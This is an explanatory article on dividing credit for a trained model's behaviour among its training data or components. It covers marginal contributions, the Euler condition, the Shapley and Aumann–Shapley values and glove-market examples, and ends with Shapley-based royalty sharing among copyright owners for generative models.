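# Dividing credit for a model's behaviour among its training data or components: the Euler condition and the Shapley value

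## How credit is divided: marginal contributions, the Euler condition and the Shapley value

Credit attribution is the problem of dividing a joint result among the things that produced it. In machine learning, the result is usually some behaviour of a trained model, such as its accuracy on a test or the probability it assigns to a particular answer. Training data and the network's internal parts produce that behaviour together. Anyone who pays for data, or who wants to find the part of a network behind a mistake, will want to know how much each data source or component contributed.

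Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, asked how much each of 1,000 patients should receive for their data. Each patient supplies a medical history and a diagnosis. A small neural network learns from these records to predict heart disease, and its accuracy is tested on the records of other patients.

A *contributor* is anything that receives credit, such as a patient's record, a whole dataset, a neuron or a layer. The *value function* v gives each group of contributors S a score v(S) for what they achieve together. For data, v(S) is the test score of a model trained only on S. For components, it is the score of the trained model when the parts in S run normally and all other parts are set to their baseline. The *baseline* is the state in which a contributor counts as absent. A training example is absent if the model never trained on it. Fixing a neuron's output at zero or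 at its average makes the neuron absent, and the choice between them can change the credits.

The *marginal contribution* of contributor i is the loss when i alone goes and everyone else stays. With N for the full set of contributors, it is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Statisticians call this leave-one-out, and people who evaluate charities call it counterfactual impact. It depends on i's setting as well as on i. Ghorbani and Zou stress that no record has a universal value, because its value would change with a different learning algorithm, a different score or different records in the rest of the training set.

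A model that guesses between two equally common diagnoses scores 50% without any patient's data, so no patient should get credit for that 50%. The amount to divide is therefore v(N) minus the value of the empty group, v(∅). From here on, we subtract the guessing score from every group's value, so v(∅) is zero.

### Two contributors, two failures

Suppose one dataset holds exam questions, another holds the answers, and a model scores 100 after training on both but 0 after training on either alone. Removing either dataset lowers the score by 100 points, so each has a marginal contribution of 100. These contributions sum to 200, but there are only 100 points to divide.

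Now suppose each dataset contains everything the model needs, so the score is 100 with either one or with both. Removing one dataset from the pair leaves the score at 100, so both marginal contributions are 0 and neither dataset gets any credit for the score.

The *Euler condition* is the requirement that all marginal contributions add up exactly to the total. The *Euler gap* is their sum minus the total: +100 for the pair in which the model needs both datasets, −100 for the pair in which each can replace the other. For any two contributors A and B a line of algebra gives the gap:

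$$[v(AB)-v(B)] + [v(AB)-v(A)] - v(AB) = v(AB) - v(A) - v(B).$$

So two contributors meet the condition only if their joint value is the sum of their separate values. Ostroy and Song (2025), in *Positively Homogeneous Saddle-Functions and Euler's Theorem in Games*, prove this for games in which two groups never do worse by merging. That assumption rules out the replaceable pair, so with two players the marginal contributions never sum to less than the total value. With three players they can. If a task worth 100 needs any two of three people, losing one person doesn't reduce the value, so the marginal contributions sum to 0.

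These failures distort decisions as well as the division of credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, describes two donors with 1,000 dollars each. They can pool all their money to fund a project worth 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. A donor who maximises marginal contribution prefers the joint project, because withdrawing from it would lose all 15 units, so the donors produce 15 units of good instead of 20. Sempere also gives an example with replaceable contributors, in which ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first release already does all the damage, so each person's marginal contribution to the harm is zero.

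One fix is to rescale the marginal contributions so that they sum to the total. Scaringi and Bianchetti (2025) include this method in *Sharpening Shapley Allocation*, a comparison of ways to split a bank's risk among its business units, but warn that it becomes numerically unstable when the marginal effects are small. It fails for the replaceable pair because their marginal contributions sum to zero, and rescaling would divide by that sum.

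### Euler's theorem and the payment of inputs

The Euler condition takes its name from a debate among economists in the 1890s about how to divide a harvest among land, labour and capital. John Bates Clark held that each input earns its marginal product, the extra output from one more small unit of it. Sceptics replied that nobody had shown these payments would add up to the harvest. They might leave part of the output unexplained, or exceed it and be impossible to make. Philip Wicksteed proved in 1894 that they do add up under one assumption. Flux pointed out the same year, in *Review of Philip H. Wicksteed's Essay on the Co-ordination of the Laws*, that Wicksteed's long proof was a case of an equation of Euler's, "a relation so well known" that Flux saw no need to prove it.

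The proof is short enough to give. A function f of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is *homogeneous of degree k* if multiplying all inputs by any positive number c multiplies the output by $c^k$:

$$f(cx) = c^k f(x).$$

If f is also differentiable, differentiate both sides with respect to c. By the chain rule the left side becomes $\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(cx)$, and the right side becomes $k c^{k-1} f(x)$. Setting c = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

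$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) = k\,f(x).$$

The left side is the total wage bill, which is the quantity of each input times its marginal product, summed over inputs. It equals k times the output, so if the output is nonzero, the two match only when k = 1. Economists call that case *constant returns* because doubling every input then doubles the output.

A farm uses 4 units of labour and 9 of land, and each input receives its quantity times its marginal product. If output is the square root of their product, it is 6, the degree of homogeneity is 1, and the marginal products are 0.75 for labour and 1/3 for land. Labour receives 4 × 0.75 = 3 and land receives 9 × 1/3 = 3, which together equal the output. If output is labour times land, it is 36 and the degree is 2. Each input then receives 36, and the total of 72 is twice the output. If output is the fourth root of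 labour times land, the degree is one half, and the shares add up to only half of the output.

Wicksteed at first thought constant returns nearly universal. According to HET Website's *The Neoclassical Theory of Distribution*, Vilfredo Pareto led the criticism of that claim, Francis Edgeworth ridiculed it, and Wicksteed withdrew it. Léon Walras and Knut Wicksell then defended the result with an argument from competition. Where returns decrease, everyone would rather own a firm and keep the residual than work for a wage, so would-be owners bid wages up. Where returns increase, everyone would rather be an employee, and wages fall. Competition therefore pushes firms to the size at which returns are constant, and constant returns near that point are enough, since the proof uses only values of c close to 1. No comparable force acts on a neural network, so whether a model's score has constant returns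 in its training data or its parts has to be settled case by case.

Friedrich von Wieser raised a different objection that bears more directly on models. Suppose three units of an input produce 10 together, while each could produce 3 elsewhere. If one unit is removed, the other two go to their second-best uses and produce 6, so the loss is 4. Paying each of the three units 4 would take 12, but the output is only 10. Edgeworth and Clark answered later economists who pressed this objection by saying that marginal units are infinitesimal, whereas Wieser-style examples remove lumps. That reply correctly defends the theorem, but it is little help in dividing credit among data owners or attention heads, each of which is either included or removed entirely. The theorem also requires a slope, which a function with constant returns can lack at a kink. The number of complete pairs in a pile of gloves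 is one such function.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed in 1953 a division that always adds up. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by a random order. Contributors arrive one at a time, every order is equally likely, and each contributor's credit is the average amount by which the value rises on its arrival. As a formula,

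$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where n is the number of contributors and |S| the size of S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i: they can come in |S|! orders, the rest can follow in (n−|S|−1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all.

When one dataset holds the exam questions and the other holds the answers, the first dataset added contributes 0 and the second contributes 100. When both datasets are complete, the first contributes 100 and the second contributes 0. In both cases, each dataset comes first in half of the orderings, so its average contribution is 50.

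The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. *Efficiency* means that the credits add up to v(N). *Symmetry* means that two contributors get the same credit if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. The *null player* axiom gives no credit to a contributor who adds nothing to any group. *Additivity* means that if a value function is the sum of two others, each contributor's credit under it is the sum of its credits under those two. This suits machine learning because a test score is often a sum over test cases, so a contributor's credit for the whole test is the sum of its credits for each case. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that it is enough to impose the axioms on games built from v's own subgames, rather than on all value functions.

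Here is a full calculation with invented numbers. Three data sources train a model, and the scores are:

- v(A) = 30, v(B) = 18, v(C) = 0
- v(AB) = 42, v(AC) = 30, v(BC) = 48
- v(ABC) = 60

A and B overlap a little. C is worthless alone or with only A, but very useful next to B.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| A, C, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
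| B, A, C | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 48 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 23 | 26 | 11 |

Every row sums to 60 because the marginal contributions in any order add up to v(N) − v(∅). The averages therefore also sum to 60, which proves efficiency. The formula gives the same answer with fewer terms. For A it is 30/3 + 24/6 + 30/6 + 12/3 = 23, where the first term is for A arriving first and the last is for A arriving last.

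The marginal contributions here are 12 for A, 30 for B and 18 for C, which also sum to 60. The Euler condition holds even though the sources interact and the two divisions give each source a different amount of credit. With three or more contributors, the gap can be zero because the interactions happen to cancel.

To see what cancels, give each group a *synergy*: its value minus the synergies of all the smaller groups inside it. The synergies are 30 for A, 18 for B and 0 for C alone, then −6 for A with B, 0 for A with C, 30 for B with C, and −12 for all three. Together they make 60. Removing a contributor destroys every synergy it belongs to, so the sum of marginal contributions counts a pair's synergy twice and a trio's three times. The Euler gap is therefore

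$$\sum_{S} (|S|-1)\, d(S),$$

where d(S) is the synergy of S and the sum runs over all non-empty groups. In the example that is −6 + 0 + 30 − 24 = 0. The Shapley value counts each synergy once and splits it equally among the members of its group, so C gets half of 30 minus a third of 12, which is 11. Contributors who need each other push the gap up, and contributors who overlap push it down.

The efficiency axiom is needed to determine the Shapley formula, even up to a constant multiple. Ghorbani and Zou state that the other three axioms are enough for this, but the Banzhaf value satisfies those three as well. It averages a contributor's additions over all groups of the others with equal weight. In the example it gives 24, 27 and 12, which sum to 63 and are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values, 23, 26 and 11.

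More than one way of dividing credit can add up to the total. Shapley compares the value with competitive wages on a farm where a landlord owns the field and peasants work it. Suppose one peasant brings in a harvest of 10 and two bring in 16. A wage equal to the last peasant's product pays each peasant 6 and leaves the landlord 4. The Shapley value gives each peasant about 3.67 and the landlord about 8.67, since there is no harvest without the landlord. Both divisions add up to 16. Shapley notes that for other production curves, a peasant's wage can be lower than their Shapley value.

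The sharpest objection to symmetry comes from data markets. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) considers a seller who copies an entire dataset and offers the copy alongside the original. Each example and its duplicate are interchangeable, so the Shapley value credits them equally, and the copier gets half the money despite adding no information. An equal split between replaceable contributors looks fair for Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus (Sempere's example), but unfair for an author and a pirate. The value function is the same in both cases and doesn't record who came first, so a rule that treats the cases differently needs that information from another source.

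The Shapley value is also slow to compute, because its formula covers 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups for each of the n contributors. When the contributors are training examples, each group requires another training run. Ghorbani and Zou approximate the value by sampling random orders of the examples and stopping partway through an order once further examples barely change the score.

### Contributors that come in amounts

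Labour and land come in quantities, and so do some of the things that shape a model, such as the weight on a training example or the strength of a signal inside the network. For these the natural margin is the economists' infinitesimal one. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games in which no single player matters noticeably. The *Aumann–Shapley value* of input i is

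$$x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)\,dt.$$

The random order is still implicit here. When a very large number of tiny contributors arrive in random order, those that arrive before any given one are almost a perfect sample of the whole, with about the same fraction t of every input. That contributor's marginal product is the slope at tx, and t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

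These credits sum to f(x) − f(0), as long as f is smooth enough along the line from 0 to x. The sum of $x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(tx)$ over all inputs is the rate at which f(tx) changes as t grows, and integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(x) − f(0). If f(0) = 0, the credits add up to the whole output, whatever the returns to scale. Otherwise, they differ from it by f(0).

Under constant returns, the formula reduces to the economists' payment. Scaling all inputs together leaves every slope unchanged, so the slope at tx equals the slope at x, and the integral is the marginal product at full size. Scaringi and Bianchetti describe the same special case in banking, where it is called Euler allocation. More generally, if f is homogeneous of a positive degree k, the slope at tx is $t^{k-1}$ times the slope at x. The integral of $t^{k-1}$ is 1/k, so the Aumann–Shapley value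 is the Euler payment divided by k. In the farm example, output was labour times land, so k is 2. The Euler payment to each input was 36, equal to the whole harvest, and the Aumann–Shapley value gives each input 18.

*Values of Non-Atomic Games, IV* (Aumann and Shapley, 1970) gives another reason to single out constant returns. If returns are constant and merging groups of players never reduces their combined total, the value is the only division that no group could improve on by leaving.

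Most functions of interest are not homogeneous, and most baselines are not zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm whose spending is the amount it buys, times the price, times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86. Multiplying each change by the slope at the end point assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate, which sum to 130.5 rather than 86. The Aumann–Shapley method instead averages the slopes along the straight line from the old values to the new ones. It assigns about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which sum to 86. Machine-learning researchers apply the same formula to a network's inputs and call it integrated gradients.

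### The same tools for data and for components

Research on training data and research on network components developed separately, with different vocabularies for these calculations. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that the methods differ mainly in what they assign credit to. They group the methods into three families by technique. The first uses perturbation. Leave-one-out retrains a model without one example, and its counterparts for components disturb a neuron or a layer and measure the change in output. This family also includes two versions of the Shapley value, Data Shapley for training examples and Neuron Shapley for neurons. The second family uses gradients to estimate the effect of a removal without performing it. The third fits a linear model that predicts the output from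 which contributors are present, and uses its coefficients as the credits.

The same formulas can divide credit among training data or among components, since they need only a set of contributors and a value function. The baselines differ more than the formulas do. Removing data means training a new network, which can learn from other examples what the missing one would have taught. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with a baseline value in a trained model, whose other parts were not trained to work without it.

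## Gloves in pairs: few contributors, many contributors and the Euler gap

Edgeworth and Clark could defend marginal products by making the marginal unit infinitesimal. No data owner is infinitesimal, but one among a million is closer to it than one among three, so the Euler condition might nearly hold when there are many contributors. Ostroy and Song work out when it does for cooperative games, which describe players only by how much each group can achieve. They do not discuss machine learning. In their games the gap usually closes as the number of players grows, but in some cases it is as wide with a million players as with two.

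### Copying a game

Ostroy and Song compare small populations with large ones by keeping the mix of individuals fixed and changing only their number. They start with n individuals, each of a different type, and make k copies of each. Then they remove one individual and measure the loss.

This needs a value for lopsided populations, such as ten individuals of one type and nine of another, whereas the original value function v covers only groups with at most one of each type. Ostroy and Song fill in the rest by letting a population divide itself into groups in the most productive way. If a population x has $x_i$ individuals of type i, its output is

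$$F(x) = \max \Bigl\{ \sum_S \alpha_S\, v(S) \;:\; \sum_S \alpha_S \mathbf{1}_S = x,\ \alpha_S \ge 0 \Bigr\}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_S$ is a population with one individual of each type in S, and $\alpha_S$ is the number of such groups that form. The number $\alpha_S$ need not be whole, so people can in effect divide their time between groups.

Time-sharing can change the game and close the Euler gap. The task worth 100 that needs any two of three people has a gap of −100. If each person instead spends half their time with each of the other two, three half-time pairs form and produce 150. If one person then leaves, the other two form a single full-time pair and produce 100, a loss of 50. The three losses sum to 150, equal to the total output, so the gap is zero.

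F has constant returns, because a doubled population can form every group twice. It is also concave: a mixture of two populations produces at least the same mixture of their outputs, since it can run both populations' plans at reduced scale. Constant returns allow a useful change of units. Write **1** for the original population, with one individual of each type, and $\mathbf{1}_i$ for a single individual of type i. Then

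$$F(k\mathbf{1}) - F(k\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1}_i) = \frac{F(\mathbf{1}) - F(\mathbf{1} - \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1}_i)}{1/k}.$$

Removing one individual from k copies of the population lowers F by k times as much as removing one k-th of an individual from the original population. As k grows, the loss from removing a whole individual therefore approaches the slope of F for a small removal, which economists call the marginal product.

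The Euler gap at scale k is

$$E_k = \sum_{i} \bigl[F(k\mathbf{1}) - F(k\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1}_i)\bigr] - F(\mathbf{1}).$$

The gap $E_k$ is the sum of the marginal contributions of one individual of each type, minus F(**1**), the output per complete set of types. The enlarged population contains k such sets, so crediting everyone with their marginal contribution would exceed total output by k times $E_k$.

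Ostroy and Song show that this gap is never negative. We can see why by averaging the n populations that each lack one individual of a different type. The average population lacks 1/n of an individual of every type, so it amounts to k − 1/n complete sets, and under constant returns its output is (k − 1/n)F(**1**). By concavity, the average output of the n populations is at most this. The full population produces kF(**1**), so removing one individual reduces output by at least F(**1**)/n on average, and the n losses sum to at least F(**1**).

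Test scores do not always satisfy this condition. When two datasets each contain everything a model needs, the gap is −100. That case cannot arise under F, because the two can work separately and their outputs are added. Test scores do not add in this way, so two models that each score 100 do not have a combined score of 200.

### Three ways the gap can behave

Suppose first that output is $F(x,y) = \sqrt{xy}$, with one unit of each input. Output is then 1. Removing either unit reduces it to zero, so both marginal contributions are 1 and they sum to 2. With two units of each, output is 2, and removing one unit reduces it to √2, or about 1.41. The loss is about 0.59 for either input, and the two losses sum to about 1.17. With ten units of each, removing one reduces output from 10 to √90, or about 9.49, and the two losses sum to about 1.03. With k units of each, the sum exceeds 1 by about 1/(4k)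 when k is large, so the excess shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

Suppose each trader owns one glove, either left or right, and a pair sells for 1, so x left gloves and y right gloves are worth $F(x,y) = \min(x,y)$. Shapley (1958) studied games of this form in *The Solutions of a Symmetric Market Game*, where a group's worth is proportional to its number of buyers or of sellers, whichever is smaller. With k left gloves and k right gloves, losing any glove breaks up a pair and lowers the total value by 1. The marginal contributions of a left glove and a right glove therefore sum to 2, however large k is. With a thousand of each, paying every trader their marginal contribution would take 2,000, but the pairs sell for only 1,000.

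The cause is a kink in the market's value at the point where left and right gloves are equal in number. Removing a left glove there lowers the value by 1, but adding one doesn't raise it. Smaller removals don't avoid the kink, because taking away half a glove still loses half a pair.

With one contributor of each kind, the square-root rule and the glove rule agree, because either contributor alone produces nothing and the two together produce 1. The rules differ only when the numbers of each kind are unequal. Under the square-root rule, nine units of one input produce more with ten units of the other than with nine, whereas under the glove rule the extra unit adds nothing. The values of the small game are therefore not enough to determine whether its gap would close in a large one, since that depends on how well contributors can substitute for each other.

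In a third pattern, each left-hand trader brings three left gloves and each right-hand trader brings two right gloves, so $F(x,y) = \min(3x, 2y)$. One trader of each kind can make two pairs, and removing either trader leaves none. With two of each, there are six left gloves and four right ones. Removing a left-hand trader reduces the output by one pair, and removing a right-hand trader reduces it by two. With three of each, there are nine left gloves and six right ones, so removing a left-hand trader doesn't change the output, while removing a right-hand trader still reduces it by two pairs. These marginal contributions, 0 and 2, add up to the output per set.

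| Copies of each trader or input | Gap for √(xy) | Gap for min(x, y) | Gap for min(3x, 2y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |

### When the gap closes

Ostroy and Song explain these patterns through the set of possible solutions. A solution is a list of payments, one per type, that adds up to F(**1**) and gives every possible population at least as much as it could produce by itself. In the balanced glove market, every split is a solution, such as 0.2 for left gloves and 0.8 for right gloves, but under the square-root rule only an equal split is. There is exactly one solution when F has a single slope in every direction at the starting population, and more than one when F has a kink there.

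No solution can give type i more than its marginal contribution, because the other types must together receive at least what they could produce without i. So if the marginal contributions add up to exactly the total, each type must receive exactly its marginal contribution. A zero gap at any k therefore implies a single solution.

If the gap is zero among finitely many individuals, it is also zero among infinitesimal ones. By concavity, removing a smaller amount never reduces the value by more per unit removed, so $E_k$ never rises as k grows. Since it cannot be negative, it stays at zero once it gets there.

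In the other direction, how the gap behaves as k grows depends on the shape of F. The functions that Ostroy and Song build from finite games are piecewise linear, like a roof made of flat panels. If the starting population lies inside a panel, removing a small enough part of it keeps it on that panel and lowers F by exactly that part's share, so the gap is zero from some finite k onwards. In the third example that happens at k = 3. If the starting population lies on a ridge between panels, the gap stays above some positive amount at every k, as it does for the balanced gloves. The square root is curved everywhere, so its gap approaches zero but is positive at every finite k.

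Ostroy and Song state that the gap is zero at scale k exactly when the function has a single slope at the starting population. This is too strong as printed, because a zero gap at any k implies a single slope but the converse can fail. For example, min(3x, 2y) has a single slope at the starting population, but its gap is 2 with one copy of the population and 1 with two. The equivalence does hold for infinitesimal individuals, and for piecewise-linear functions it holds once k is large enough, which is what their later result on finite k requires.

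In two-person games the gap does not change with scale. If the players can produce a and b separately and a + b + g together, then

$$F(x,y) = ax + by + g\,\min(x,y),$$

and the gap is g, the gain from cooperation, at every k. Ostroy and Song call games with g = 0 constant-sum: the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, whatever they do. The dataset of exam questions and the dataset of answers have a = b = 0 and g = 100. Copying that game a thousand times in the way Ostroy and Song describe leaves a gap of 100 per pair.

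### One spare glove

The Euler condition can hold with only a few contributors. Suppose three people own one glove each, two left and one right, which together make one pair. Removing one left glove doesn't change the number of pairs, because the other can replace it, but removing the right glove reduces the number by 1. The credits 0, 0 and 1 add up to the total, and they are the only solution.

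The Shapley value divides credit for the same pair differently. The owner of the right glove completes a pair unless they arrive first, so they do so in four of the six possible orders and get a credit of 2/3. The owner of a left glove completes a pair only by arriving second, right after the right glove, which happens in one order of the six and gives a credit of 1/6. In synergy terms, each left glove has a synergy of 1 with the right glove, and the trio has a synergy of −1. The Euler gap is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, but splitting each synergy equally still gives the left gloves some credit.

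As with the three data sources, the two rules disagree although the Euler condition holds. Here the solution is also unique, which limits how Proposition 10 of Ostroy and Song can be read. According to the proposition, the Shapley value coincides with the payments in Euler's theorem if F has a single slope at the starting population. That is false for the three glove owners but true for the game with infinitesimal players, because the Aumann–Shapley value equals those payments under constant returns.

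Shapley's 1967 paper tabulates the value for glove markets of different sizes. In the entries with twice as many left gloves as right ones, the two rules converge as the market grows.

| Right gloves | Left gloves | Shapley value of a right glove | Shapley value of a left glove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.733 | 0.133 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.774 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.802 | 0.099 |

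The marginal contributions are 1 and 0 in every row. The Shapley value moves towards them as the market grows, but is still some way off at twelve traders. A trader's arrival completes a pair only if the earlier arrivals hold more gloves of the opposite hand than of the trader's own. In a small market, this depends partly on luck. In a large one, the earlier arrivals closely match the whole market's mix of gloves, in which left gloves are more plentiful, so a trader with a right glove almost always completes a pair and a trader with a left glove almost never does.

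In a balanced market of any size, every trader's Shapley value is 1/2 by symmetry, while their marginal contribution is 1.

Whether the two rules agree in a large market depends on how fast the surplus grows relative to the market. According to *The Asympotic Shapley Value for a Simple Market Game* (Liggett, Lippman and Rumelt, 2005), Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik settled two cases in 1969. In the market, each seller has one item, which is worthless to the seller, and each buyer values an item at 1, so sellers and buyers correspond to left and right gloves. If the ratio of buyers to sellers stays fixed at anything other than one to one as the market grows, a seller's Shapley value tends to 1 when there are more buyers and to 0 when there are more sellers. If instead the difference in numbers stays fixed, for example at five extra sellers, the value tends to 1/2, as it would in a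 balanced market.

Liggett and colleagues fill in the cases between. They show that the surplus has to be compared with the square root of the number of traders. If u is the number of extra sellers divided by that square root, a seller's value tends to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_0^\infty \frac{x^2}{u^2 + x^2}\, e^{-x^2/2}\,dx \qquad (u \ge 0).$$

At u = 0 this is 1/2, and it falls towards 0 as u grows. For a market of 5,050 sellers and 4,950 buyers, u is 1 and the formula gives about 0.17. Removing any one seller would not reduce the market's total value, so a seller's marginal contribution is exactly 0. A buyer's is 1, so the Euler condition holds. Yet even with 10,000 contributors, the two rules differ by about 0.17 for each.

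Despite that difference, traders have little reason to leave the market. A seller and a buyer together receive about 0.9965 under the Shapley value, and they could make 1 by leaving to trade with each other, a gain of less than 0.004. *Large Games* (Wooders and Zame, 1987) proves that, in a broad class of large games, groups can gain very little by rejecting the Shapley value, and that this potential gain shrinks as the game grows. *Values of Large Games* (Shapley, 1964) had already shown that, for a general class of markets, the value converges to the competitive outcome as the set of traders grows with the mix of types kept the same.

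Liggett and colleagues prefer the Shapley value for near-balanced markets. They find it preposterous that a million sellers facing a million and one buyers should each get the full price of 1, and that adding two sellers should cut the price to 0. Shapley gives a reason why traders in surplus might earn something. If there are 101 left gloves and 100 right ones, the left-glove traders can pay two of their group to stay home, which puts right gloves in surplus. This would mean one fewer pair, but the threat is credible and might well raise the price of left gloves.

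That argument is about bargaining power, so it has less force when the aim is to trace what produced a result, because gloves can't bargain or collude. But marginal contributions have a weakness here too. Any one left glove adds zero to the market, but zero would be badly wrong for the left gloves as a group, because there would be no pairs without them.

### Truthful reporting

Ostroy and Song connect the Euler gap to honesty. In their model, the group chooses the outcome with the highest total benefit, so it has to ask individuals how much they value each outcome, and an individual might lie to get a larger share.

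Suppose a seller has an item that is worth nothing to the seller and 1 to the only buyer, and the two agree to split the reported gain equally. An honest buyer pays 0.5 and keeps 0.5. A buyer who claims to value the item at 0.6 pays 0.3 and keeps 0.7. Now add a second seller with an identical item. Competition brings the price to 0, so the buyer keeps the whole gain of 1 and has no reason to lie. Neither seller can raise the price by claiming to value the item, because the buyer would buy from the other.

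Both sellers and the buyer in the larger market receive exactly their marginal contributions, which is why none of them can gain by lying. An individual's report does not affect what the others could achieve without that individual, who can therefore increase the payment only by increasing the true total. An honest report already leads the group to the outcome where that total is highest.

If the gap is zero, everyone can receive their marginal contribution at once and nobody gains by misreporting. If it is positive, the total is too small for that, so somebody receives less than they contribute, and Ostroy and Song show that such a person can gain by misreporting. With infinitesimal individuals at a kink, some solution gives any chosen individual their full marginal contribution, but no solution does this for everyone. With finitely many individuals, every solution may give everybody less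 than their marginal contribution. This happens under the square-root rule with ten units of each input, where each unit receives 0.5 but contributes about 0.513.

Ostroy and Song relate this result to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms, a standard family of payment rules under which participants do best by reporting truthfully. One version pays each participant their marginal contribution, even if the payments add up to more than there is to share. For the lone buyer and seller, the payments total 2 but there is only 1 to share, so an outsider has to supply the missing 1, which is the Euler gap.

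The protection covers only false statements about what outcomes are worth to the person reporting. It does not stop a seller in a data market from copying somebody else's dataset. The copy changes the list of contributors, which the theorem takes as fixed, and it can reduce the original owner's marginal contribution to zero.

### When every newcomer is a new type

Ostroy and Song end by warning that constant returns are hard to reconcile with Adam Smith's principle that the extent of the market limits the division of labour. Under Smith's principle, a bigger market makes people more productive by letting them specialise. Under constant returns, replication doubles output because a doubled population can split into two halves that each do what the original did. In a very large population, self-sufficient groups can then be tiny compared with the whole and still do as well per head as any larger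 group. Ostroy and Song add that constant returns can fail if the variety of types grows along with the number of individuals, because the newcomers are then not copies of anyone and a doubled population need not contain two versions of the old one.

They draw no conclusion about training data, but the warning has an implication for a corpus, the texts a language model trains on. Suppose every new document differs in some useful way from all earlier ones. Growing the corpus from one million documents to two million then doubles the number of types but leaves only one document of each. In the notation of the replication argument, n doubles and k stays at 1. The results about large k therefore do not apply, and the size of the corpus is no reason to expect a small gap.

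The argument still fails if every document in the corpus is literally duplicated. Duplication does give k = 2, but the second copies usually improve a model much less than the first ones did, so the score does not double. Removing one copy of a document may barely lower the score while the other copy remains. The marginal contributions could then sum to far less than the total, giving a negative gap, which F cannot have.

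The replication argument is most likely to hold between these extremes, where there is a fixed set of document types and many interchangeable but not identical documents of each type. Even there, doubling the number of documents of every type would have to double the score. A score with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers on a test, cannot keep doubling.

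## A handful of data owners sharing one model's royalties

The developer of a model can't negotiate with every author on the web, but could sign contracts with a few publishers or picture agencies. Results about large markets don't apply to so few owners, because each holds a large block of data and their marginal contributions need not add up to the model's total value. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes paying such owners according to their Shapley values.

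### A value for one generated picture

Test accuracy is no use for a model that paints, because a painting has no right answer. Wang and colleagues instead ask how likely a model with different training data would have been to produce the same picture. Let x be the content a user got from the deployed model, which trained on everybody's data. For each set of owners S, let $p_S(x)$ be the probability of x (for images, the probability density) under a model that trained only on the data of S. The value of S is

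$$v(S; x) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)},$$

where $p_\emptyset$ belongs to a base model with none of the owners' data. With logarithms to base 2, the value rises by 1 each time the picture becomes twice as likely.

The Euler gap depends on whether value is measured on a logarithmic scale. Suppose A's data makes a picture twice as likely, B's data does the same, and together they make it four times as likely. In base-2 logarithms, the values for A, B and both together are 1, 1 and 2, so the gap is zero. Measured as gains in probability, in units of the base model's probability, they are 1, 1 and 3, and the gap is 1.

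Wang and colleagues compute each owner's Shapley value $\phi_i$ and pay owner i the fraction $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$ of the money set aside for data. Data that makes x less likely can have a negative Shapley value, which they replace with zero in both the numerator and the denominator. They use fractions because the Shapley values are measured in log-likelihood rather than money, and nobody knows what revenue a model with half the owners' data would have earned. They concede that this weakens the case for the Shapley value in particular, because the efficiency axiom loses its meaning once only ratios matter. A rule without that axiom, such as the Banzhaf value, might do as well.

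The developer also wants a share, so Wang and colleagues suggest adding it as one more contributor and valuing any set without it at zero. The Shapley value then splits each synergy among m owners equally m + 1 ways. The developer gets exactly half of the total if the owners' contributions add up, and at least half if further owners bring diminishing returns. In tests on a Van Gogh-style painting and a Sprite logo, the developer's share was markedly higher than the data owners' shares. *AME* (2026) extends the approach to several types of contributor at successive stages of the generative pipeline.

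### Painters, logos and medical abstracts

In the painting experiment, Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt represented four copyright owners. The base model trained on the other artists in WikiArt, a collection of about 80,000 works, and Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four. They did the same with the logos of Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. They used Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, for both experiments and averaged the shares over 20 pictures. For text, they trained a language model with 410 million parameters on general web pages and fine-tuned it on combinations of five sources: PubMed Abstracts, PubMed Central, Wikipedia, GitHub and EuroParl, a multilingual European corpus.

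The owner whose style the picture resembled received the highest share. For medical abstracts, PubMed Abstracts had the highest Shapley value and PubMed Central's was also high, while Wikipedia's was small but positive and EuroParl's was negative. For EuroParl text, EuroParl's value was high and the others were close to zero. In another test, where the target images showed aquarium fish, the owner of aquarium fish images had the highest share, followed in order by the owners of images of other fish, aquatic mammals and furniture.

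These tests check that the ranking is sensible, which is easier than checking the amounts, because nobody has an independent figure for how much Monet contributed to a generated picture. Leave-one-out might well have given the same ranking for owners as different as Monet and Rembrandt.

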